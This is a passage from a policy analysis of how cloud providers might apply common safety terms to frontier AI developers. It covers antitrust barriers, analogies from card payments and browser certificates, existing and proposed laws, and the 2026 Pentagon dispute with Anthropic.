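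Official inquiries offer stronger evidence about individual companies. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In 2025, Oracle denied that anyone had breached its main cloud but told customers that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers. Nobody has published an inquiry like the board's into a neocloud, but neoclouds are younger and have held fewer secrets for less time, so their cleaner record is weak evidence of better security.

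The government came close to setting one security standard for clouds with and without labs. The AI Diffusion Rule included baseline security obligations for data centres that wanted to be "validated end users", which could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Three paragraphs of those obligations were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. They would have applied to all approved sites, and an inspector could have compared one site with another. BIS never enforced them, and the November rule formally removed most of the framework.

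For now, the strictest security terms that unaffiliated clouds are known to accept come from their customers, as in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave. Such terms may produce good security, since OpenAI has a strong incentive to protect its models, but they aren't evidence that clouds are strict with developers.

### Dependence on a few customers

Before disciplining its largest customer, a cloud provider has to consider what would happen if that customer left. Figures from 2025, along with SpaceX's 2026 contract with Anthropic, show roughly how much a provider could lose. The figures come from company reports, except the one for Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

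| Provider | Large AI customer | Extent of the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Microsoft | 71% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Nebius | Microsoft | Contract worth about $3.5 billion a year, 30 times Nebius's total revenue in 2024 |
| Oracle | OpenAI | Contract worth about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in the year to May 2025 |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Rent of about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 |
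| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 45% of commercial orders not yet fulfilled at the end of 2025 |

The rows measure different things, and losing a share of future orders is less urgent than losing a share of this quarter's income. CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which should make it less dependent on Microsoft, but losing any of these four customers would still be difficult.

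Microsoft's position is easier than the table suggests. It had $282 billion of revenue in the year to June 2025, most of it from products such as Office and from ordinary cloud customers. It could therefore survive a dispute with OpenAI, whereas Nebius could hardly survive one with Microsoft. In this respect an integrated hyperscaler is better placed to be strict than a neutral neocloud, though the hyperscaler's stake in the lab may make it less willing.

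Debt makes the neoclouds' position worse. CoreWeave owed almost $19 billion by September 2025, having borrowed to buy chips before customers paid for them. In the second quarter of that year it made an operating profit of $19 million and paid $267 million in interest. Microsoft accounted for about $860 million of its revenue that quarter, or $66 million a week. If CoreWeave had suspended Microsoft for one week and lost the fees, the loss would have been more than three times its operating profit for the quarter.

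Whether CoreWeave would lose the fees depends on the contract. Meta's contract protects CoreWeave's income if Meta fails to fix a serious breach, but suspending OpenAI for misuse would put CoreWeave in breach and might also leave it owing damages. In either case, lenders would not welcome a safety decision that interrupted customers' payments, because much of CoreWeave's debt is secured on its chips and the customer contracts that pay for them.

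Oracle can absorb a larger loss than a neocloud can, but by late 2025 it had borrowed more than $100 billion and was planning data centres around OpenAI's orders. If it cut OpenAI off, it would need another tenant for some of the largest data centres, and only a handful of companies could fill them.

### Does scarcity give the cloud the upper hand?

Supporters of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that frontier developers want more chips than they can get, so a cloud that evicts one customer should soon find another, and a developer that knows this will accept strict terms.

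Suppose a developer pays $3 billion a year and has three years left on its contract. The cloud lawfully ends the contract and loses $0.5 billion in rent during the two months it needs to prepare the chips for a new customer. If the new customer pays 10% less for the remaining 34 months, the cloud loses another $0.85 billion, for a total of $1.35 billion. If chips have become so scarce that the new customer pays 10% more, the cloud gains $0.85 billion and comes out $0.35 billion ahead. A cloud can therefore lose little, or even profit, by removing a developer during a shortage.

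That is a real but unreliable source of power. Clouds would be stricter when chips are scarce, so a developer's safety obligations would depend on hardware prices when it signed its contract. Newer chips also push down the rent for older ones. A cloud that ends a developer's contract in the third year may be unable to rent out the same chips at the original price, even if customers are queuing for the latest ones.

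Clouds also have to choose what to ask for. A company in a strong position can demand higher prices, bigger deposits, longer contracts or safety terms, but only the first three help it pay its debts. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is the most telling evidence of how clouds choose. Advanced chips were in short supply when the two companies signed it in 2025, yet CoreWeave gave up the right to cut OpenAI off over misuse. Microsoft provided most of CoreWeave's revenue, so perhaps CoreWeave wanted a second large customer badly enough to concede almost anything except the price.

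A cloud provider also has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. During a shortage, it might be able to insist on an audit certificate from a new customer. But it has much less leverage over an existing customer that stops cooperating in the second year of a multi-year contract, unless the contract lets the provider change the terms or leave.

The November rule removes some of this dependence on the market. A Chinese developer that dislikes one overseas cloud's ownership checks gains little by switching to another, because that cloud needs the same licence for the same customer. A cloud that draws most of its income from such customers still has a strong reason not to check too closely who owns them. But it can refuse them without handing the business to a competitor, provided BIS catches the competitors that cheat.

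## Could the terms be made the same at every provider?

If the law separated clouds from labs, Amazon Web Services, Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and the neoclouds would still compete for the same few frontier developers. The first cloud to tighten its terms would risk losing customers to the others. Uniform terms would remove that risk only if someone could enforce them at every cloud.

### How one lax cloud undoes a common standard

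Suppose six clouds could each host frontier training, and each has a 90% chance of requiring an audit certificate. The chance that all six require one is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so a developer without a certificate has a 47% chance of finding a cloud that will host it. If it needed approval from all six, its chance would be 0.1^6, or one in a million. Real clouds face the same market pressures and wouldn't decide independently, so the exact figures mean little. But rules are far easier to keep uniform when a company needs every provider's approval than when it can pick one.

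A cloud with lax terms still needs enough chips to host a developer's training run, and a provider with 2,000 can't host a run that takes 100,000. But neoclouds can borrow against a long contract with a large developer to buy chips, so a lax cloud could sign the customer first and build the capacity afterwards.

The table shows the same problem from the clouds' side, with invented profits in billions of dollars a year. Two clouds compete for developers whose business is worth 4 in total. If only one cloud waives the certificate, it wins 3.5 of that. Waiving costs a cloud 0.3 in expected lawsuits and lost reputation.

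| | Cloud B requires the certificate | Cloud B waives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud A requires the certificate | A earns 2.0, B earns 2.0 | A earns 0.5, B earns 3.2 |
| Cloud A waives it | A earns 3.2, B earns 0.5 | A earns 1.7, B earns 1.7 |

Each cloud earns 1.2 more by waiving the certificate, whatever its rival does. Both therefore waive it and each earn 1.7, although each would earn 2.0 if both required it. An expected penalty above 1.2 for waiving the certificate would make requiring it more profitable, as in the earlier model of a single cloud.

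Competition policy may make this worse, because rules that help customers leave an expensive cloud also help them leave one with strict safety terms. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching clouds. The Vanderbilt bill would ban fees for moving data out and discounts for committed spending, and Ramzanali would also require clouds to work with one another's services. These are sensible remedies for high prices, but without a common safety rule they would make it cheaper for developers to move to a cloud with laxer terms.

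### An agreement among clouds

Both clouds in the table would be better off if neither waived the certificate, so they could agree not to. The agreement would need a way to catch cheating, because each cloud would still have an incentive to waive the certificate and contracts are usually secret. It could also violate antitrust law, because it would be a deal between competitors about which customers to refuse.

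If cloud providers agreed to turn away developers who rejected a common set of safety terms, American lawyers would call it a joint refusal to deal, or group boycott. A single company may generally choose its own customers, but a court may rule an agreement like this illegal outright, especially if the competitors together control something the refused customer needs in order to compete. Otherwise, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

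A 1961 Supreme Court case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, closely resembles the plan for clouds. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave its seal to those that passed. Radiant's burner failed twice, and the company alleged that gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. It also alleged that the tests weren't objective and that some of its competitors influenced them. The court allowed the case to go ahead, holding that such a boycott would be illegal even if its victim was too small for the public to notice the loss. If clouds jointly refused chips to developers that failed a test, and some of those clouds owned labs, a rejected developer could make much the same complaint.

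A safety purpose may not do much to protect an agreement between cloud providers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Cloud providers would have a stronger legal position if they kept competing on price and service and agreed only on an objective test run by outsiders.

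In a 2021 article for the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined which forms of cooperation between AI companies on responsible development could cause problems under competition law, mainly that of the EU. They found tensions but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing their cooperation carefully. EU law can exempt an agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Hua and Belfield mostly considered developers that accept limits on themselves. An agreement among cloud providers would be riskier because it would impose limits on developers that had no part in making it.

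Even the possibility of an antitrust lawsuit deters companies from cooperating. Just Security, a legal affairs site, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust fears as a central reason for not cooperating more. The US antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning rules that protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions.

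The risk became concrete that September, when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown in AI development that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). This is only an accusation, but a cautious lawyer at a cloud company would notice it.

#### The safe harbours on offer

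Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), it would give AI developers an "affirmative defense" when they cooperate in good faith and solely to counter a covered security risk, such as the theft or weaponisation of American models by adversaries. A company could still be sued, and would have to show in court that it met the conditions. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) stresses that the bill keeps existing rules against price-fixing and monopolisation.

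The bill would do little to help cloud providers adopt a common standard. A joint refusal to serve a developer that skips its safety tests probably wouldn't qualify for the defence, because that developer isn't a foreign adversary stealing a model. The summary also describes the protection as being for AI developers. If the law followed that wording closely, Google could claim the defence, but cloud providers without an AI lab, which the neutral-cloud hypothesis favours, might not be able to.

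PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, describes a broader safe harbour in a Senate bill, S. 5105. It would let private entities share information, or agree to delay or limit AI, after giving written notice to the Justice Department's antitrust chief. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks. Wording like that might cover cloud providers. Neither kind of safe harbour is known to have become law.

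A wider exemption looks unlikely. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also asking for more regulation (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big companies agree with the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

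An exemption may not be necessary. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. One long-standing option is to describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But private parties could still sue after a favourable answer, and a developer that had lost its chips would have good reason to. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has suggested that Congress copy the antitrust exemption that already covers the sharing of cyber threats. That might protect the reports that clouds would need to pool to catch a developer splitting a training run among them. Sharing information is easier to defend than agreeing to refuse a customer, and it is probably the most that clouds could safely do together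 without a new law.

### How the card networks did it

Competitors can also agree on one standard, as payment card companies did in 2004. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB aligned their security programmes in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses of any size that store, process or transmit card details. Its twelve groups of requirements cover areas such as encryption, access to data and regular security tests.

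Cloud providers could copy how the card industry divides this work. A joint council maintains the standard and trains assessors, but it doesn't punish anyone. Each card network sets its own enforcement rules and applies them through the banks that handle merchants' card payments. A network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. As a last resort, a merchant can lose the right to accept cards. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

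Adoption was slow until refusing cost money. In early 2006, by Visa's count, 12% of its largest American merchants had shown that they complied. Visa then offered banks rewards for compliant merchants and threatened to fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a 2007 deadline. By the end of 2007, the share had reached 77%.

Organisations found it easier to pass the yearly assessment than to stay compliant. Verizon's *Payment Security Report* measures the share that still meet every requirement when assessors check them between yearly validations. It was 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and rose to 43.4% in 2020. Verizon sells security assessments and draws on its own case files, so these figures don't cover all merchants. They suggest, though, that compliance with a uniform rule can be very uneven. Certification doesn't guarantee security either. The retailer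 Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within months hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

It would be useful for clouds to separate writing the terms from enforcing them. A standards body could define an audit certificate for developers, and each cloud could decide on its own whether to require it. That would carry much less antitrust risk than a joint refusal to serve developers without one, as long as the clouds really did decide separately and rivals didn't control the audit.

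The card networks also have leverage that clouds lack. A shop that Visa rejects can't simply replace it with Mastercard, because many customers carry only one of the two. Since shops need both, neither network gains much by being lax. A developer that Azure rejects, however, can do all its training at Oracle if Oracle has the chips. A voluntary certificate backed by one cloud, or even most of them, would leave the incentives in the table unchanged.

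### How browsers police certificate authorities

Browser makers hold certificate authorities to common rules, even though they compete with each other and one of them runs an authority. A certificate authority is an organisation that confirms a website's identity by issuing it a digital certificate. Each browser relies on a list of authorities it trusts. If an authority is not on the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning, which makes its certificates almost worthless.

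Browser makers and authorities agree on baseline requirements in a joint forum, and each browser maker decides separately whom to trust. They do remove authorities:

- In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within weeks.
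- Symantec, one of the largest authorities in the world, repeatedly issued certificates improperly. Google announced a gradual withdrawal of trust in 2017, and Symantec sold the business.
- In June 2024 Google said that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after a series of compliance failures. Mozilla and Apple followed, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business.

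Symantec was punished despite its size, which suggests that a gatekeeper can discipline a large company. The phased withdrawals of trust also gave websites time to replace their certificates, so the gatekeeper could punish a certificate authority without cutting the public off from those sites.

Google owns both Chrome, which accounts for about two-thirds of the world's browser use, and a certificate authority, Google Trust Services. It could treat its own authority more leniently than competing ones, as the leniency claim predicts for integrated clouds, but two arrangements limit this.

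Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs since 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that year. Anyone can read these logs, and the operators can't delete an entry without being noticed, so a researcher can look for improper certificates from Google's own authority, Google Trust Services, in the same way as for those from any other. Authorities also have to explain their failures on a public bug tracker that Mozilla runs, and Google's has had to do so.

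The independence of the other browsers probably matters more. A website needs a certificate that works in Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. If Chrome excused Google's certificate authority for a serious failure, Mozilla or Apple could still remove it, and the authority's customers would have to get their certificates from another one. The strictest major browser therefore in effect sets the minimum for everyone. A developer, however, needs only one cloud provider, so the laxest provider sets the minimum.

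This doesn't prove that Google treats its own certificate authority exactly as it treats others. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, and Google Trust Services may simply be well run. The logs make such a comparison possible, but nobody can yet make one for clouds and labs.

Logs would be easier for clouds to copy than independent vetoes. A public register could list each very large training run, the data centre's operator and the date of the developer's certificate, with commercial details sealed until after release. Google Cloud's entries for DeepMind would appear beside those for Anthropic. To reproduce the vetoes, the law would have to make developers depend on several independent bodies at once. For example, a developer might need a certificate both to rent chips and to have any cloud sell access to its model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell other companies' models to business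 customers, so a developer that got past one lax data centre would still lose sales elsewhere.

### What the law asks of compute providers today

A statute that bound every provider would avoid the antitrust problem, because providers that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also mean that no provider could legally win customers by waiving the requirement. Apart from export controls, existing rules mostly put safety duties on developers and security duties on cloud providers.

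| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Safety duty on a compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers | None in its role as a provider |
| EU NIS2 directive | In force | Clouds and data-centre services, among others | Security measures and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | None |
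| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Large frontier developers | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers that take part | None known |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers and operators of large clusters | Identify large customers and be able to shut them down |

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties apply whichever cloud the developer uses, so moving the work to a lax provider doesn't remove them. But the Act doesn't require cloud providers to check anything before they rent out chips, or to switch the chips off afterwards. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a powerful model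 that its developer uses only internally.

NIS2 comes closest to imposing a uniform duty on European clouds. It requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, whether or not they own an AI lab. Under its preamble, "data centre service" doesn't include a company's own data centre used for its own purposes. A lab that moved from a cloud to private compute could therefore fall outside this part of the law, although the AI Act would still require it to protect its most capable models.

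The European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. If so, they would face rules on fair dealing and easier switching. Neither initiative, as announced, would require cloud providers to ask developers for proof of safety tests.

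American law is similar in this respect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in internal use of their models. Because of that last requirement, it covers work on private compute better than most laws do. The federal government has so far preferred requests to requirements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)).

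A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would create one national standard that overrides some state action. Haworth, who directs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, objects that it replaces "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A national standard would suit cloud providers, which serve the whole country from a few sites, but it could also set weak terms for all of them.

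SB 1047 came closest to the duty discussed here. It covered clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records, and be able to shut down everything the customer was running. This clause applied to customers, but the bill also required developers to be able to shut down their own covered models, including those on private compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after a long fight, mostly over its duties on developers.

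#### A duty that includes in-house use

A new law could combine the two halves of SB 1047 by binding anyone who operates a large cluster, whatever it is used for. It would cover internal use, as Heim and colleagues wanted, so an operator would need to see a certificate before giving chips even to its own research division.

The law would also need to settle which developers require a certificate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against basing this on the compute used to train each model. OpenAI's small o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It is also hard to say what counts as training, since a developer may have to restart a failed run or use one model to generate training data for the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies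 that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or on compute.

Although they weren't writing about clouds, their approach suits providers, which can count a company's chip-hours much more easily than the computation behind one model. A company would also gain nothing by splitting a run into several jobs at the same provider, but it could still gain by splitting the run among providers that don't pool their reports.

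### Who signed the White House accord?

The nearest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the text fits on one page and sets out four layers of safety controls, with no penalties and no timeline. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the companies agreed to it, but neither company signed.

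On 3 December the signatories agreed to deadlines. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

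The accord therefore doesn't cover the two largest clouds, Amazon Web Services and Azure. Oracle and the neoclouds aren't among the six either. Google and SpaceX rent out chips, but their reported promises concern their own models and don't require them to demand anything of customers. Nvidia could in theory ask chip buyers for evidence of an audit, but no reported commitment requires it to.

The accord still covers most of the leading American labs, whoever runs their machines. OpenAI's promise applies to its work on Azure even though Microsoft did not sign, which shows why a duty on developers is easier to make complete than a duty on cloud providers. The accord does not cover the labs that Microsoft and Amazon run themselves. Microsoft's own framework is more detailed than the accord, but the accord does not require Microsoft's lab to hire an outside auditor, which its competitors have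 promised to do.

A cloud provider could use the accord without waiting for a law. From January, it could ask every large developer for proof that it has appointed an auditor. This would be a weak check, because each signatory chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. But it would fairly test whether a hyperscaler treats developers equally, because the company would have to produce the same proof for its own lab.

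Making the accord binding would be a bigger step, and the White House is considering it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord could define which companies it covers, so it could apply to Amazon and Microsoft as AI developers even if they didn't sign. It would need another clause to cover them as cloud providers.

### What would a neutrality duty allow?

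The Vanderbilt bill includes a legal duty to treat customers alike. Such a duty seems well suited to supporting uniform safety terms, but its effect would depend heavily on how a court interpreted a few words in the bill.

Section 102 would bar a cloud provider from discriminating "among similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. The rule expressly covers users that the provider owns, invests in or partners with. The provider would have to publish its policies on denying service, and anyone injured by a violation could sue for three times the damage. Ramzanali's explanation of the clause refers to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but that phrase does not appear in the bill.

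One reading of the clause supports equal safety terms. A cloud provider that required an audit certificate from every large developer would be treating them all alike. If it exempted a partner, a rival could compare its own treatment with the published policy and sue, so enforcement would no longer depend on a regulator discovering a private favour. The clause might even apply to CoreWeave's promise not to cut off OpenAI's service over misuse, if a court regarded that promise as better access than Meta received.

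The other reading would forbid a cloud provider to turn away a careless developer. Suppose two companies want the same chips on the same terms, but only one has tested its models. If no statute requires tests, both are acting lawfully. The careless company could argue that the two are similarly situated because they match in order size and ability to pay, which are all that matter to a cloud provider. The bill doesn't define "similarly situated", so the provider would have to persuade a court that safety practices count.

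The damages clause would make clouds reluctant to refuse a careless developer. If a refusal cost the developer $1 billion, the developer could recover $3 billion plus legal fees. Even a 10% chance of losing such a case would give the cloud an expected loss of $300 million. Serving the developer would create no similar claim under the bill. A cloud trying to limit its legal risk would therefore serve the developer, so the neutrality duty, though meant to prevent favouritism, would discourage strict enforcement of safety terms.

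American railroads are common carriers, which means they must carry goods on reasonable request. In 2009 Union Pacific asked its regulator for permission to refuse certain long-distance shipments of chlorine, a poisonous gas, because of the danger to cities along the way. The regulator ruled that the railroad had to quote a price, because other federal agencies already set the safety rules for such shipments and the railroad could not replace them with its own stricter judgement. A neutral cloud provider under the same model could enforce the safety rules in the law but could add very little to them.

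Adding "lawful and reasonable use" to the bill would help only slightly. A court might decide that training a dangerous model without tests was unreasonable, or it might take "reasonable" to mean that a customer shouldn't overload the network. Wording like this would settle more:

> A provider shall not supply computing capacity above the threshold to any user, including itself and its affiliates, that lacks a safety certificate required under this Act. Users with and without the certificate are not similarly situated. A provider shall not refuse a lawful user on any other ground relating to the safety of that user's models, except as this Act permits.

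The opening sentence makes refusal a duty, because clouds that were merely permitted to refuse could compete by accepting developers anyway. It also covers private compute and in-house labs. The second sentence gives clouds a defense if a careless developer sues. The last sentence is the most debatable, because it stops a cloud from inventing a safety objection to hurt a rival but also stops a conscientious cloud from requiring more than the law does. Since a cloud can judge little about a model for itself, that is probably a reasonable compromise, provided that the public body behind the certificate keeps its requirements up to date.

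This wording could also work without structural separation. Congress could let Google keep both its cloud and DeepMind, but require it to hold a certificate for DeepMind's runs on the same terms as for a customer's. Google's in-house use would still need closer inspection than a customer's.

### Clouds in other countries

A national law generally applies only within a country's borders, but developers can train models remotely in data centres abroad. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight of compute would need to be multilateral, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. They also thought that foreign customers, particularly public bodies, might trust American cloud providers less if those providers reported to the US government. A country with strict rules could therefore lose both training runs and part of its cloud industry.

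A government can extend its rules abroad by regulating the company, the product or the chips. Regulating the company is the simplest. The United States could require American developers to hold a certificate wherever they train their models, and American cloud providers to ask for one at their sites in Ireland or Malaysia. These rules would not cover a foreign developer using a foreign cloud.

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. This gives the EU some of the leverage of a card network, because a company that wants European customers can't avoid the rules by renting chips elsewhere. The EU doesn't have this leverage over developers that don't sell in Europe.

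Conditions on chip exports could extend the terms to foreign clouds. The November 2026 remote-access rule already makes some chip exports depend on who will use the data centre, and an export licence could also require a foreign cloud to check its large customers' safety certificates. The condition would apply to new shipments, and enforcing it would require inspectors or reliable reports. Other governments might also resent an American safety rule imposed through chip sales, particularly if American labs had helped write it.

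*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger system, meant to make it possible to halt dangerous training anywhere. It would combine a worldwide register of chips, customer checks, licences, limits on production and hardware built to stop at a set amount of computation. The paper compares this system to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and concedes that the political will and some of the technology don't exist yet.

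Clouds could apply common terms if the governments that host most of the world's large data centres recognised one another's certificates for AI developers. A developer could then earn a certificate in Britain and use it in Texas, and a cloud in either place could turn away a developer that had none. China would be the hardest case, because a Chinese developer that trains on Chinese-made chips in a Chinese cloud and sells only at home needs nothing from an American exporter or the European market. Only an agreement with Beijing would bring such a developer under the same terms.

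## Who would stop the power to cut off compute from being abused?

If every cloud applied the same safety terms, a developer that failed to meet them would have nowhere else to rent chips. Whoever judged compliance could therefore close almost any lab without its own data centres. A cloud might use that power on a whim or for profit, and a government might use it to punish a developer it dislikes. Either might also cut off a developer by mistake, which would hurt everyone who relies on that developer's models.

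### A cloud acting in its own interest

Musk said SpaceX could take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, which shows how vague the grounds for cutting off a developer can be. A cloud provider that sold off its own AI lab could still have a motive to misuse such vague grounds. During a chip shortage, as in the earlier example, it can profit by ending a contract early and charging the next customer more. So a neutral provider might accuse a developer of a safety breach to escape a contract it signed when chips were cheap.

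A rule could take away this profit by making the cloud provider give the developer any gain from renting the chips to someone else. Meta's contract with CoreWeave partly does this by deducting the rent CoreWeave gets from a new customer from what Meta still owes. A neutrality duty would also let the developer sue. But a judge refused to make AWS restore Parler's service while Parler sued, and an AI developer in the same position could miss a whole generation of models before winning its case.

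### The Pentagon's order against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to isolate the AI developer Anthropic through its business partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

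In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct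 any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Read literally, the ban was an order to cut off Anthropic's compute. Anthropic rented most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which, along with Microsoft and Oracle, share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The ban applied regardless of whether a supplier had its own lab or whether the military would ever use the model running on the supplier's chips.

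The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's ban. It excluded the company from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the wider ban, but Hegseth didn't withdraw it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, noted that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

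### What the cloud companies did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude. All three assured customers that it would remain available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, which cites CNBC. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could offer Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. No public record shows a cloud provider taking chips away from Anthropic, and Amazon increased its investment in Anthropic that April.

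Microsoft (2026) also supported Anthropic in court, asking the judge in a 10 March brief to suspend the designation for existing contracts. The Pentagon had allowed itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no time, so they would have to review and rebuild their products at once.

Microsoft warned that working with Anthropic would carry new risks even where the designation permitted such work. An official can damage a developer without a valid order, because the developer's partners have to consider what the official might do next. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

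### Two courts disagree

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, had not given the company a chance to respond before acting, and had misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage.

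The Pentagon's risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which the government later stopped defending. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the assessment emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader procurement-security law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever its motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges didn't think the Pentagon could keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen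 Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

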